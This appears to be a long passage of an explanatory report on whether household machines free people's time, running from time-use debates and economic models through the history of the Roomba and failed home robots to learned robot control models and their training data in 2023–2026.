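In 2025, adults who lived with a child under six spent an average of 2.3 hours a day on childcare as their main activity. Women averaged 2.8 hours and men 1.7. Adults whose youngest child was six or older averaged 47 minutes.

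Childcare time seems to have grown while housework shrank, but the size of the increase is uncertain. Aguiar and Hurst found that employed women's childcare time was nearly constant from 1965 to 1993 and then rose by 2.6 hours a week by 2003. The average held steady in the earlier period even though the share of employed women with a child at home fell from 46 to 38 percent, so time per mother rose somewhat.

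Aguiar and Hurst doubt the later jump in childcare time. The American Time Use Survey, which supplied the 2003 figures, was designed partly to measure time with children, and its interviewers record who was present during most activities. Coders may therefore have counted as childcare some activities that earlier surveys classified differently. As a check, Aguiar and Hurst used 1997 and 2002 time diaries of children in another long-running study and found that parents' active time with the children rose by at most half an hour a week.

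Counting play as home production would also shrink the measured fall in housewives' time by 1.7 hours a week, because it would add half an hour in 1965 but 2.2 hours in 2005. The 2005 figure comes from the newer survey, so it may contain the same distortion.

### Where the time went

If women cut their housework by 11 hours and men added four, families may have gained free time, and Aguiar and Hurst think they did. They found that men and women each worked almost eight hours a week less in 2003 than in 1965, counting both paid work and housework. In the published version (2007), they put the gain in leisure at roughly 6 to 9 hours a week for men and 4 to 8 for women.

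Ramey (2007) objected that Aguiar and Hurst had classified activities inconsistently over time and had counted as leisure some activities that people do not much enjoy. After her corrections, weekly leisure had risen by 1 to 4 hours for men and 3 to 5 for women. Ramey and Francis later estimated that weekly leisure for people aged 25 to 54 rose from 32.5 hours in 1900 to 37.1 in 1980, then fell to 32.2 by 2005.

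The two sides nearly agree about women's housework but disagree about their paid work. Ramey and Francis, using employment statistics, estimate that women aged 25 to 54 added 12 hours of paid work a week between 1960 and 2005. Aguiar and Hurst, using time diaries, find an increase of three to five hours from 1965 to 2003 for a wider age range. The first estimate implies that women replaced housework with paid work, while the second implies that they kept more than half of the time they saved on housework for themselves.

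### Engines of Liberation

*Engines of Liberation* (Greenwood, Seshadri and Yorukoglu, 2005) makes the best-known argument that machines did free women's time. About 5 percent of married American women had a paid job in 1900, and about half did in 1980. Greenwood and colleagues built a model of the economy to estimate how much of this rise cheaper appliances could explain.

Each household in the model has a man who always has a job and a woman who either works 40 hours a week or does not work for pay at all. It makes home goods n from durable equipment d and hours of housework h, in fixed proportions:

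n = min{d, ζh}

In the model, a household with the old technology needs 58 hours of housework a week. With the new equipment, it needs 18 hours and gets eight times as much output. The price of the equipment, measured in hours of work, falls by 8.3 percent a year, so rich households buy first and others wait. Women's pay also rises from 48 to 59 percent of men's.

In this model, the share of married women with jobs rises from zero to 51 percent in the long run. Cheaper equipment alone accounts for 28 points of the rise, and the narrower pay gap alone accounts for 10. The other 13 points come from combining the two, because a higher wage draws more women into jobs when housework takes 18 hours than when it takes 58.

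These results depend heavily on the figures of 58 and 18 hours, which come from Lebergott. Ramey traced his estimate for 1900 to a misread table and a hypothetical example. The 40-hour difference between the two figures equals the model's working week, so the new machines free exactly enough time for each woman who gets them to work full-time. In Ramey's diary data, married women without jobs still did 43.5 hours of household work a week in 1975, though that total includes care and shopping, which Lebergott's figures exclude.

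The model also limits how much more households can produce, because the new equipment comes as a single bundle of fixed size. An hour of housework becomes about 26 times as productive while output rises only eightfold, so hours have to fall. Households cannot use the machine to do far more washing, as Cowan's housewives did.

In a related criticism from 2003, which Ramey summarises, Larry Jones, Rodolfo Manuelli and Ellen McGrattan argued that the result came from the fixed proportions and from the rule that women work full time or not at all. In their own model, better home technology draws people into paid work only if home goods and market goods are complements. If a home-cooked dinner and a restaurant dinner are substitutes, a better kitchen keeps people at home. Greenwood and colleagues have a partial answer. When they let households buy any amount of equipment and women work any number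 of hours, the machines still accounted for slightly more than half of the observed rise in women's employment.

The timing does not clearly support either side. Ramey argues that the record does not fit the theory, because total housework barely changed when appliances were spreading fastest, and market hours fell relative to home hours between 1900 and 1960. Bridgman calls the evidence "broadly consistent" with the theory. Output per hour of home production grew by 2.0 percent a year from 1948 to 1977, almost as fast as in the market economy, and women were moving into paid work in large numbers during those decades. But Bridgman measures output by the cost of inputs, so a family that buys a second freezer raises its measured productivity even if the freezer saves no time.

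Other causes may also explain the rise in women's employment. Ramey cites work by Stefania Albanesi and Claudia Olivetti on reproductive medicine and infant formula. Bridgman points to employers' refusal to hire married women, which the economic historian Claudia Goldin documented. Greenwood and colleagues accept that office jobs and changing social norms may have mattered. Their model can show that appliances could have caused such a rise, but not that they did.

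### When cheaper machines free time

Ramey's small model, in which cheaper machines cut housework only if they replace a person's time readily enough, also gives the size of the effect. A household values the goods it buys, C_m, the goods it makes at home, C_h, and its leisure, l:

U = μ ln(C_m) + ν ln(C_h) + (1 − μ − ν) ln(l)

The weights μ and ν say how much it cares about bought and home-made goods. It makes home goods from machines K and its own hours N_h. As before, θ is the weight of machines and ε the elasticity of substitution. The household earns a wage w for each of its N_m hours of paid work and rents machines at a price q, so its budget is

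C_m + qK = wN_m

The household chooses the cheapest mix of machines and time. It keeps adding machines until the last dollar spent on them yields as much as the last dollar's worth of its own time, which gives

K/N_h = [(θ/(1 − θ)) × (w/q)]^ε

Because utility is logarithmic, the household also divides its resources in fixed proportions. It spends μ/ν times as much on bought goods as its home goods cost, counting its own time at the market wage:

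C_m = (μ/ν)(qK + wN_h)

Putting this into the budget and dividing by wN_h gives the ratio of paid to unpaid hours:

N_m/N_h = μ/ν + (1 + μ/ν) × qK/(wN_h)

The last fraction is what the household spends on machines relative to the value of its time at home. Replacing K/N_h with the expression above leaves

N_m/N_h = μ/ν + (1 + μ/ν) × (θ/(1 − θ))^ε × (w/q)^(ε − 1)

The exponent ε − 1 determines the direction of the change. Suppose θ = 0.5 and μ = ν, and machines become cheaper until w/q has risen from 1 to 4. Leisure takes a fixed share of time in this model, so total work is constant. The last two columns show a household that does 60 hours of paid and unpaid work combined each week.

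| ε | Paid/unpaid hours before | After | Unpaid hours before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 9 | 15 | 6 |
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 15 | 15 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 2 | 15 | 20 |

The same fall in price can therefore cut housework by more than half if machines readily replace household time, or raise it by a third if they do not.

The example exaggerates both effects because it starts with a household that spends as much on machines as its time at home is worth, and real appliances cost much less than that. Greenwood and colleagues put spending on household appliances at about 0.5 percent of GDP in 1988, while the Bureau of Economic Analysis's estimate of all household production in 2024 was equal to nearly a fifth of GDP. If machines cost 5 percent of the value of a household's time, quadrupling w/q moves the ratio only from 1.1 to 1.4 when ε = 2, and from 1.1 to 1.05 when ε = 0.5. Familiar appliances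 may cost too little for a fall in their price to change hours much in either direction.

Estimates of ε fall on both sides of 1. Ramey got 0.8 by comparing the growth of appliances per hour of housework with the growth of wages relative to appliance prices, but cautions that the regression's statistical properties make the result only suggestive. Wages relative to appliance prices rose about 60-fold between 1900 and 2005, yet the ratio of market to home hours hardly changed. Bridgman uses an estimate that implies an ε of about 1.2, and Bridgman's accounts support a value above 1. Labour's share of the value of home production fell from 50 percent in 1929 to 37 percent in 2010, as expected if cheaper equipment replaces time easily, although the equipment counted here includes the house itself.

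Aguiar and Hurst consider a different substitution, in which households replace their own time with goods bought in shops. In their model, higher wages reduce home hours if bought goods readily replace time. When the elasticity of substitution between the two is 2, a fourfold rise in wages cuts time on the chore by 60 percent without any machine. This fits the years after 1965, when time spent on laundry and cooking fell most, and it suggests that a forecaster who counts only household machines will miss part of what reduces housework.

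The time-use diaries that Aguiar and Hurst analyzed also cast doubt on the assumption that total work stays the same. If paid and unpaid work together fell by almost eight hours a week, people took some of their gains as leisure, which neither model accounts for.

### Homes with and without machines

National averages mix the effect of machines with everything else that changed, so some researchers have compared households or places directly. *Appliances and their impact*, by Michael Bittman, James Rice and Judy Wajcman (2004), used 1997 Australian data on both time use and appliance ownership. Ramey reports that it found no link between owning appliances and time spent on home production. The study cannot rule out a large time saving, however, because families with the most washing and cooking have the most reason to buy machines and might have done even more housework without them.

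Martha Bailey and William Collins (2008) compared parts of the United States to test another claim by Greenwood and colleagues, that appliances made children easier to raise and so helped cause the baby boom. They found no link between appliances and fertility either.

*Liberation Technology* (2026) examines the same question through the earlier spread of the sewing machine in Massachusetts, a centre of the early American clothing industry. It separates machines in homes from machines in factories by using business directories that list shops selling sewing machines as household appliances. As the machines spread, poorer women took more paid work, married less and had fewer children. Wealthier women responded only to machines in the home, and they became more likely to marry, had more children and did less paid work. A machine that made home life more productive could make staying at home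 more attractive, as Jones, Manuelli and McGrattan's model predicts when home and market goods are substitutes.

The clearest evidence for liberation comes from electrification, a much larger change than a new appliance. In *The Effects of Rural Electrification on Employment* (2011), Taryn Dinkelman studied South Africa's programme to connect rural homes to the grid after apartheid. Officials did not choose communities at random, so simply comparing those with and without electricity would mislead. Dinkelman therefore used the slope of the land to estimate the effect. Power lines cost more to build on steep ground, so flatter communities were more likely to get electricity for reasons that had little to do with their job prospects. The method works only if slope did not affect women's employment in some other way.

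Women's employment rose by about nine percentage points within five years in the communities that gained electricity because of their terrain. Women's wages fell, which suggests that electricity mainly increased the number of women looking for work rather than employers' demand for their labor. Electricity also let people run small businesses from home, so time freed from housework explains only part of the rise. Many of these families had been cooking over wood fires, and a first electric stove and light saved them far more work than a dishwasher could save in an Australian kitchen in 1997.

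## 2001 to 2022: robots cleaned floors but did not fold laundry

Household appliances of the twentieth century needed someone to load, push or feed them. Home robots were meant to work without that help. Between 2001 and 2022, companies showed or sold robots that were supposed to vacuum, mow, cook, fold clothes and provide companionship, but only those that cleaned floors or cut grass sold in large numbers.

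### How the first robot vacuums worked

The Swedish appliance maker Electrolux worked on a robot vacuum cleaner for more than a decade. *A robotic vacuum cleaner* (1998), a note in the journal Industrial Robot, describes a disc-shaped prototype that used ultrasound to avoid objects. It followed the walls for one lap of the room, then moved at random until it had covered about 90 percent. Electrolux put the robot on sale in 2001 as the Trilobite. Stone, Brooks and colleagues (2016), in *Vacuum Cleaners (Annotated)*, call it the first commercial home robot, although the Swedish company Husqvarna had been selling a robot lawnmower since 1995.

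The Roomba followed in September 2002 at about $200, a tenth of the Trilobite's price. Its maker, iRobot, was an American company with roots at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and had mostly built military and research robots. Jones, one of the Roomba's inventors, explains in *Don’t Fear the Robot* (2020) how the team kept the price down. An ordinary vacuum cleaner draws about 1,400 watts, and a battery small enough to fit under a sofa would last about a minute at that power. Jones and a colleague, Paul Sandin, instead used a rotating brush like the one in a hand-pushed carpet sweeper. It cleaned less deeply, but that was enough for a robot that runs every day. Jones added a tiny three-watt vacuum late in development, after members of a focus group heard that the robot didn't have one and halved the price they were willing to pay.

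People clean a floor in parallel rows, but a robot can do this only if it can measure its position. Estimating position by counting wheel turns fails after a while because wheels slip and the errors add up. Around 2000, a good enough positioning system would have added more than $1,000 to the Roomba's cost, so the team designed the robot to work without one. It drove forward until one of two switches behind its bumper closed. If the left switch closed, it spun right until the path was clear, and if the right switch closed, it spun left. Because the robot was round, it could always turn on the spot to escape.

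A simple formula shows what random movement costs. Suppose a robot cleans a strip of width w at speed v in an empty room of area A. If it moves in perfect rows, it finishes in time T = A/(wv). If it moves at random, it keeps crossing floor it has already cleaned, and the share of the floor covered after time t is roughly

coverage(t) = 1 − e^(−t/T)

A robot moving at random covers about 63 percent of a floor in the time T it would need to clean the whole floor in rows, and 98 percent in about 3.9T. In their patent, *Method and system for multi-mode coverage for an autonomous robot*, Jones and Mass (2007) allow 5T to be confident of reaching 98 percent. A robot that cleans a 20-centimetre strip at 30 centimetres a second would need less than six minutes to clean a 20-square-metre room in rows, and about 28 minutes at random with that allowance. The extra 22 minutes matter little to an owner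 who is out at work.

Furniture makes this worse by dividing a room into compartments, and the robot spends most of its time in the one where it started. Jones and Mass compare this to gas leaking slowly from one chamber into the next. In one version they describe, the robot responds to about one collision in ten by following the obstacle's edge, for about four metres on average, before it goes back to bouncing. It can also clean a small area in a spiral.

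Later Roombas added features that were too expensive for the first model. VentureBeat's *Sweeping changes*, based on interviews with iRobot's managers, describes these changes. Early Roombas had no charging base, so the owner had to pick up the robot after each run. Later ones returned to a base by following an infrared beacon. The Roomba 900 series used a camera to map the home and locate itself on the map, a technique called visual simultaneous localisation and mapping. Stone and colleagues note that this technique was already about twenty years old by the time home robots used it, so in this case the capability existed long before a product that households could afford. The i7 of 2018 stored its maps between runs, so an owner could send it to a particular room.

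### Sales, and the robot mower

Fortune's *The history of the Roomba* (2013) reports that iRobot had sold a million Roombas by 2004. The total was 16 million by 2016, according to Stone and colleagues, and more than 50 million by 2025, according to Bondoro's *iRobot*, a summary of the company's bankruptcy case. *Executive Summary World Robotics 2025* (2025), from the International Federation of Robotics, the industry's trade body, reports that manufacturers sold 20.1 million consumer robots in 2024, of which 97 percent were for domestic tasks and only 536 robots were for care at home.

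The growth rate is less certain than the scale. LiveNews.co.nz's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026), a reprint of the federation's latest press release, reports sales of almost 34.2 million consumer robots in 2025, up 37 percent. These figures imply about 25 million for 2024, well above the federation's earlier count. The sample of manufacturers changes every year, and the federation strongly discourages comparing its reports.

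The other success on Jones's list is a robot mower, Husqvarna's Automower. Like the early Roomba, it goes over the same ground again and again. It trims a little grass each time, so it matters little which strip it cuts on a given day. Because a lawn has no walls to keep a mower from reaching a road or a flower bed, most models on sale in 2019 needed a boundary wire. iRobot announced a mower called Terra that used beacons instead of wire and cut in straight lines, but shelved it in 2020.

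### Why iRobot went bankrupt

On 14 December 2025 iRobot (2025) announced that it had entered Chapter 11, the American court process for restructuring a company's debts. Its main manufacturer, Shenzhen Picea Robotics, would receive all the shares, and existing shareholders would get nothing.

iRobot's revenue fell from a peak of nearly $1.6 billion in 2021 to about $682 million in 2024 (Rogelberg 2025, *‘It’s a cage match’*). Rivals, many of them Chinese, sold robot vacuums for less. iRobot cut its prices and spent more on research, which reduced its profits. In August 2022 Amazon agreed to buy the company for $1.7 billion, and iRobot later borrowed $200 million to keep operating while competition authorities reviewed the purchase. The two companies abandoned the deal in January 2024 after European and American regulators objected, leaving iRobot with the loan.

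Tariffs then raised the cost of Roombas made in Vietnam. iRobot expected them to add more than $23 million to its costs in 2025, but its annual revenue had already fallen by about $900 million, so tariffs were at most a late contributor to its bankruptcy. According to *Roomba maker files for bankruptcy, weighed down by debt and tariffs* (Selyukh, 2025), iRobot's US revenue fell by 33 percent in its last reported quarter, and it owed Picea nearly $100 million.

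Colin Angle, iRobot's co-founder and its chief executive for most of this period, blames the regulators who opposed the Amazon deal and a Chinese market that favoured domestic firms. He has an interest in that explanation, but he also concedes that iRobot's mopping feature lagged behind its competitors'.

None of these causes was a loss of interest in robot vacuums. iRobot still held about 42 percent of the US market and 65 percent of the Japanese market in 2024. Roombas kept improving under the company's new owner. *iRobot Debuts Five Self-Emptying Roombas, Most Under $1,000* (Davis, 2026) describes a $1,000 model with laser mapping, cameras for avoiding obstacles, a mop, and a dock that empties the dustbin. That price is about what position sensing alone would have added to the first Roomba.

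### The robots that failed

Jones lists eleven robot businesses that had closed by 2020, including the makers of the companion robot Jibo and the laundry robot Laundroid. The table below shows four of the best-known attempts to build home robots for something other than cleaning floors.

| Product | What its maker promised | Price | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jibo | A talking tabletop robot that recognised family members, told stories and took photographs | $499 in a 2014 crowdfunding campaign, $899 at launch in 2017 | The company sold its assets in 2018 and the servers closed |
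| Laundroid | A cabinet the size of a wardrobe that sorted and folded a load of clothes | About $16,000 (planned) | Seven Dreamers, its Japanese maker, went bankrupt in April 2019 |
| FoldiMate | A machine that folded shirts and trousers | About $980 (planned) | The company closed in 2021 without bringing it to market |
| Moley kitchen | Two robot arms above a hob that copied a chef's recorded movements | About £10,000 (planned in 2015), £248,000 in 2020 | It remained a luxury product |

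Jibo did very little that its owners needed. By the time it reached customers, smart speakers could play music and answer questions for a fraction of the price. Jones argues that robots with human features lead people to expect an inner life the robots don't have, and that owners stop switching them on once they have seen all the tricks. Angle saw a similar problem with a videoconferencing robot that iRobot built with Cisco. The company advertised a long list of uses, and people would not buy the robot unless it did everything on the list.

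Bigger companies have not done much better. The Gadgeteer's *Home Robots in 2026* (2026) reports that Amazon still requires an invitation to buy Astro, a $1,599 robot that patrols the house and carries small items. Samsung promised its rolling projector robot Ballie for summer 2025, missed the date and removed the sign-up page.

The laundry machines at least addressed a chore that people dislike, but Laundroid was slow and expensive. It took roughly five to ten minutes per garment, so a load of 30 would have taken two and a half to five hours. In the American time diaries for 2025, laundry took a man and a woman together 20 minutes a day, or about 120 hours a year. If folding takes half of that time and an hour is worth $20, a machine that did all the folding would be worth about $1,200 a year. A $16,000 Laundroid would then take 13 years to pay for itself, and its owner would still have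 to load it and put the clothes away.

FoldiMate's planned price of $980 easily passes the same test, but the machine did less of the work. The owner had to pick up each item, shake it out and clip it to the front of the machine, which is a good part of the work of folding. The machine also could not fold socks, underwear or sheets.

The Moley kitchen could repeat a recorded recipe only if every pan and ingredient was where it had been in the recording, so a person still had to shop, prepare the ingredients and set everything out. An American man and woman together spend about 400 hours a year preparing food. At £15 an hour, that time is worth £6,000 a year, so a kitchen costing £248,000 would take about 41 years to pay for itself even if it did all the cooking.

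### A robot that folded towels in 2010

Research on folding was further along than these products suggest, but the folding was very slow. In 2010 Jeremy Maitin-Shepard, Pieter Abbeel and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, programmed a two-armed robot to fold towels it had never encountered. Ness (2010) describes the work as solving a key problem in robotics, how to handle objects that change shape.

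The robot picked up a towel that someone had dropped on a table, turned it in front of its cameras, and changed its grip until it held two corners. It finished the fold partly in the air and partly on the table, then put the towel on a stack. Finding the corners was the hard part. TechNewsWorld reports that the team's algorithm used only the geometry of the cloth, so the towel's colour and pattern did not matter. According to the abstract, quoted in Boing Boing's *Robot folds laundry* (2010), the robot folded all 50 single towels and also worked through a pile of five.

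Each towel took about 25 minutes on average, and Torrone notes in *Towel folding robot* that the team's video runs at 50 times real speed. The robot may sometimes fail despite its perfect score, because one that fails on one towel in twenty would still have about an 8 percent chance of folding 50 in a row. Towels are also among the easiest laundry to fold because they are flat and rectangular.

Twelve years later another Berkeley team had a system called SpeedFolding that folded 30 to 40 garments an hour, up from an earlier record of three to six folds an hour, according to *UC Berkeley's Robot Breaks Speed Record .. for Folding Laundry*. It succeeded on 93 percent of attempts. Like the robots that companies began to bring into homes after 2022, SpeedFolding learned part of its method from examples, but in 2022 it was still a laboratory system with its arms fixed above a table.

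### Why some chores resist

A robot can work out where every part of a dinner plate is from six numbers, three for its position and three for its orientation. A dropped towel has no such short description. It can crumple in countless ways, with its corners hidden inside the heap, and it changes shape again as soon as the robot touches it. The Berkeley robot therefore spent most of its 25 minutes looking at the towel and changing its grip, and relatively little of it folding.

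Controlling contact force is another difficulty. A person washing up by hand presses hard on a burnt pan and lightly on a wine glass, and tightens their grip when a wet glass begins to slip. They sense force and slip mostly through their fingertips, and a camera cannot supply that information. The early Roomba only needed to detect whether it had hit something, which takes two switches.

Floor cleaning also tolerates mistakes unusually well. If a Roomba misses a patch under the table on Monday, it will probably cover it on Tuesday. A robot putting away dishes that misses the edge of a shelf by two centimetres breaks a plate, and running it again won't repair the plate. Random movement worked for vacuuming and mowing because every pass leaves the floor a bit cleaner or the lawn more even, but it usually makes a half-folded shirt worse.

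Homes are also full of objects that a robot has never encountered. At a trade show in January 2018, Laundroid jammed on a reporter's black T-shirt, and its makers said they had been using brightly coloured shirts in demonstrations. Stone and colleagues wrote in 2016 that software for recognising objects in three dimensions was common at AI conferences but had been in development as a product for only a few years. The Roomba mostly avoids the problem because it can turn away from a chair leg, a shoe or a sleeping dog without telling them apart, though for years it got caught on cords and rug tassels.

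Most chores are chains of steps, and errors add up along the chain. If each of n steps succeeds with probability p, and a failure at any step spoils the job, the chance of finishing without help is

P = p^n

A job with 20 steps succeeds about 82 percent of the time if each step is 99 percent reliable, and 36 percent of the time if each step is 95 percent reliable. At SpeedFolding's 93 percent success rate, a robot would fold a basket of 30 garments without a failure only about one time in nine. Failures are less serious in laundry than in cooking because a failed fold is easy to redo, but if a robot regularly needs help, its owner has to stay home. Angle makes the same point about the Roomba, which has to clean a home "20, 50, or 100 times in a row" to count as a success.

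Lastly, a household robot must be safe around small children. A robot vacuum is low, light and slow, so it can do little harm. An arm strong enough to lift a full casserole from the oven can injure a child who runs into its path. Factories fence off such arms, but a kitchen is too small for a fence and the family needs to use the room. The federation lists stricter safety and reliability requirements and the disorder of real homes among the reasons care robots have sold so poorly.

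### Boxes and open rooms

Appliances avoided almost all of these difficulties decades earlier, because engineers changed the task instead of copying the person who did it. A washing machine tumbles clothes in water and detergent inside a closed drum, which works whatever shape they are in, so it doesn't need to recognise a shirt or find its corners. It handles 30 garments at once, so the length of the cycle hardly matters. Its locked door keeps children out. A dishwasher replaces scrubbing with jets of hot water, which removes the risk of gripping a glass too hard.

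Washing machines and dishwashers work well because their designers control everything inside them, but a person still has to load and unload them. Before a wash, someone collects the clothes, checks the pockets and sorts by color. Afterwards, someone untangles and folds each item and puts it in the right person's drawer. A machine can wash the whole load at once, but these jobs require handling garments one at a time, and each garment is soft and takes a different shape each time. Loading, sorting, folding and putting away therefore remain manual after washing is automated.

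For decades, commercial laundries have used machines to fold hotel sheets, with workers feeding in the edges. But hotel sheets come in a few standard sizes, and a laundry processes thousands of them a day. A family washes a few dozen different garments a week, which is too little laundry to justify an expensive machine, and the garments vary too much for a cheap one. FoldiMate, like the hotel machines, needed a person to feed it. Laundroid was designed to work without that person and ended up slow and expensive.

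Floors and lawns can't be put inside a machine, so the machine has to move over them. The robots that succeeded still needed simplified surroundings. Owners picked up toys and cables before the vacuum ran, and put wire around the lawn for the mower. Stone and colleagues note that robot vacuums work only on flat areas, while real homes have single steps and staircases. The robots also don't copy human movements. Angle remarks that people used to imagine a humanoid pushing an upright vacuum cleaner, which would be about the most complicated and expensive way to build a robot vacuum.

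Jones advises inventors to look for a new way of doing a task that uses established technology and costs less than existing solutions. One of his later robots, Tertill, stays in the garden and controls weeds without pulling them up. It cuts their tops off every day and disturbs the seedlings with its wheels until the weeds die. This approach explains why some household robots succeeded and why so few did. For most chores, such as putting away the shopping, nobody has found a simple action that a machine can repeat until the job is done.

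The technical and economic causes of these failures are therefore hard to separate. The Berkeley robot could fold towels in 2010, but it was too slow and expensive for any household. Laundroid's price was high partly because the task was hard. Social barriers mattered less for folding robots than for appliances such as dishwashers, which Japanese households bought in far smaller numbers than British households did. Almost no folding robots reached the shops, so few people had the chance to refuse one.

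### Do robot vacuums save time?

There is little direct evidence that robot vacuums have noticeably cut housework, even though tens of millions are sold each year, partly because the American Time Use Survey does not ask who owns one. An article in The Conversation, by members of the team that surveyed AI experts about domestic tasks, reports that household robots have outsold all other robots since as early as 2010. However, its estimates of freed time come from the experts' predictions. The team's simulation, in which automation could bring another 5.8 percent of women in the UK and 9.3 percent in Japan into the labour market, is based on the same predictions, so neither measures what robots have done so far.

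In the 2025 diaries, people aged 15 and over spent an average of about 20 minutes a day cleaning indoors. If half of that time goes on floors and a robot takes over three-quarters of the floor work, someone who lives with a robot saves seven or eight minutes a day, or almost an hour a week. If one person in five lives with a robot, the average across the whole population falls by only a minute and a half a day, which is even harder to detect in national figures than the dishwasher's effect.

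Owners may save even less than an hour a week, because someone has to clear the floor, cut hair out of the brushes, refill the mop tank and free the robot from under the sofa. The robot also makes daily vacuuming normal in homes that used to be vacuumed weekly, just as the electric vacuum cleaner led people to clean carpets more often in the 1920s. The floor is cleaner, but the robot saves only the time that people used to spend on the weekly clean.

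## 2023 to 2026: robots with learned control enter homes

The first Roomba worked because its designers could write down a few rules that would eventually clean any floor. Nobody has found such rules for folding a shirt or loading a dishwasher, so since about 2023 most developers of household robots have stopped writing rules for each chore and instead trained large models on recordings of people doing it. Robots trained this way now fold towels for commercial laundries, and since July 2026 some residents of San Francisco have been able to hire human-shaped robots to clean their homes. A person steers each of these robots from another building, so the chores still take a person's time.

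### From camera image to movement

A robot foundation model is a large model that developers pretrain on broad data and then adapt to control robots on particular tasks. The most common kind, the vision-language-action model, turns camera images and an instruction directly into arm movements. Google DeepMind introduced the term "vision-language-action model" in 2023 with RT-2. The American company Physical Intelligence has since produced a widely used series, from π0 in October 2024 to π0.7 in April 2026.

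Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues (2026) explain the steps in detail in *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks*. They adapted π0.5 to control a simulated robot with two arms, a bending torso and a wheeled base, with one camera on its head and one on each wrist. The model divides each picture into 256 patches and converts each patch into a token, a list of numbers that represents what the patch shows. Other tokens represent the robot's joint positions and the task. π0.5 normally receives the task as a written instruction, such as "fold the towel", but the team had a fixed list of 100 tasks and gave each one its own learned code instead.

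All these tokens go together into a network that has already learned from pictures and text. Nobody has to show the robot every kind of mug, because the network has learned from ordinary photographs what mugs look like. A smaller network, the action expert, then produces the movement. It outputs 30 commands at a time, each made up of 21 numbers: three for the base, two for the torso, seven for each arm and one for each gripper.

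The action expert starts from random numbers and turns them into a movement in small steps. Engineers call this flow matching. In training, they take a movement a that a human demonstrator made, mix it with random noise ε, and use a number t between 0 and 1 to set the proportions:

x(t) = tε + (1 − t)a

At t = 1 the mixture is pure noise, and at t = 0 it is the demonstrator's movement. As t rises, the mixture changes at the rate ε − a, and the network learns to predict this rate v from the mixture, t and the tokens. When the robot has to act, there is no demonstrator, so the program draws fresh noise and works backwards in steps of size Δ:

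x(t − Δ) = x(t) − Δ × v

Suppose one of the numbers sets how far the gripper opens, the right value is 0.8, and the noise is −0.4. The rate is the noise minus the right value, −0.4 − 0.8 = −1.2. Each of the ten steps subtracts 0.1 times the rate, which adds 0.12, so the number ends at 0.8.

Starting from noise helps because people do the same chore in different ways. If half the demonstrators reach around a cup on the left and half on the right, a network that always gave one best answer would average the two and push the hand into the cup. A network that starts from noise tends to go to one side or the other, depending on the random noise it starts with.

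Robots usually carry out only part of each batch of commands before the model plans again from new pictures. *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) describes a system that plans 50 commands and executes at most 32, so it can react to a slipping plate before the planned movement ends. For longer chores, a second model divides the job into short instructions for the first. π0.7 works this way, and can also receive a generated picture of how the scene should look after the next step. According to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*, π0.7 combines a four-billion-parameter language model with an 860-million-parameter action expert.

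Other companies are also betting on broad pretraining, but with different training data. Rivière and Denain (2026), in *Where Autonomy Works*, an assessment for the research group Epoch AI, report that 1X derives its robot's actions from a model that learned to generate video, while SkildAI pretrains in simulation on many robot bodies.

### Where the training data come from

There is no stock of recorded robot movements comparable to the existing web text that language models learn from. Companies mostly create the data by teleoperation, in which a person controls a robot remotely while a computer records the camera images and every command. The BEHAVIOR Challenge, a benchmark of household tasks run from Stanford University, supplied 20,000 such recordings for its 2026 contest. They cover 100 tasks and total 1,950 hours, or about six minutes each.

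Some tasks need thousands of demonstrations. Google DeepMind's robot laced shoes in 70 percent of attempts after 2,000 demonstrations of an easy version, but in only 40 percent after 3,000 demonstrations of a messier one. Pretraining reduces the amount of new data a task needs. Physical Intelligence used less than nine hours of task-specific recordings for most tasks in the "Robot Olympics", a set of difficult challenges such as turning a key in a lock, though its average success rate was only about 52 percent. The Toyota Research Institute ran 1,800 real and 47,000 simulated test attempts, and on nearly all tasks its pretrained model did at least as well as models trained on that task alone.

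The Robot Olympics also weakened one explanation for why dishes and glasses are hard for robots, which is that a camera cannot feel force. The contest's designer recalls in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* that he assumed inserting a key and spreading peanut butter would require force sensors, but Physical Intelligence's robots had none. With enough recordings, a model can evidently infer a good deal about contact from images, although a success rate near one half is far too low for handling wine glasses.

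Robots can also learn from their own attempts. Physical Intelligence trained π0.7 on data from many kinds of robots, videos of people, and recordings of robots working without human control, including poor attempts. Training on poor attempts would normally lead a model to imitate them, so the company labelled each recording with its speed and quality and asked for high quality when running the model.

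Paying customers are another source of training data. Weave runs laundry-folding robots in a San Francisco laundromat. It reports in Physical Intelligence (2026) that when Physical Intelligence added Weave's recordings to the pretraining data, repeated missed grasps fell by 42 percent and the number of times a remote worker had to step in fell by half. This gives companies a reason to put robots to work before the robots can do the job alone.

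### Epoch AI's assessment in February 2026

Rivière and Denain rated six household tasks, counting only what robots did without human control. Their scale had five steps: early research, significant limits in the lab, validated in the lab, pilot deployment and production deployment. None of the six tasks had reached pilot or production deployment.

| Task | Rating | What robots had done | Speed compared with a person | Evidence from new homes |
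|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fold basic laundry | Validated in lab | 95% success on T-shirts and shorts, 75% on harder items such as jeans | About 5 times slower on towels, at least 10 on jeans | Yes |
| Tidy a bedroom | Validated in lab | Put items away and made beds, often after a failed first try | Slow; companies speed up the videos by as much as 10 times | Yes |
| Clean a kitchen | Significant limits | Loaded larger dishes, wiped counters, scrubbed a pan | From 40% slower to more than 4 times slower | For parts of the job |
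| Take out the trash | Significant limits | Carried a bag outside, but never closed one | About 10 times slower | No |
| Water plants | Significant limits | Poured water, some of it on leaves and floor | Up to 2 times slower | No |
| Cook simple meals | Early research | Made a sandwich or an omelette, cooked shrimp | 2.5 times slower for the sandwich | No |

The laundry success rates of 95 percent for T-shirts and 75 percent for jeans come from Physical Intelligence. At those rates, the robot would get through a basket of 30 T-shirts without a failure only about one time in five, and through five pairs of jeans about one time in four. Its speed also depends heavily on the state of the garment. An inside-out T-shirt from the dryer takes it about twenty times as long as it takes a person.

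Dyna Robotics has the best record outside a laboratory. Its robot folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours with a success rate of 99.4 percent and no human help, at about 60 percent of a person's speed. At that rate of success, the chance of folding 30 items in a row is about 83 percent, compared with about 11 percent for Berkeley's SpeedFolding robot in 2022. Dyna's robot folds about 40 shirts an hour, hardly more than SpeedFolding, so the progress since 2022 has mostly been in reliability. Dyna also folded more than 200,000 towels for ten commercial clients in three months, and 99 percent of them met the required quality. But those clients send stacks of identical towels, which are much closer to a hotel's sheets than to a family's washing.

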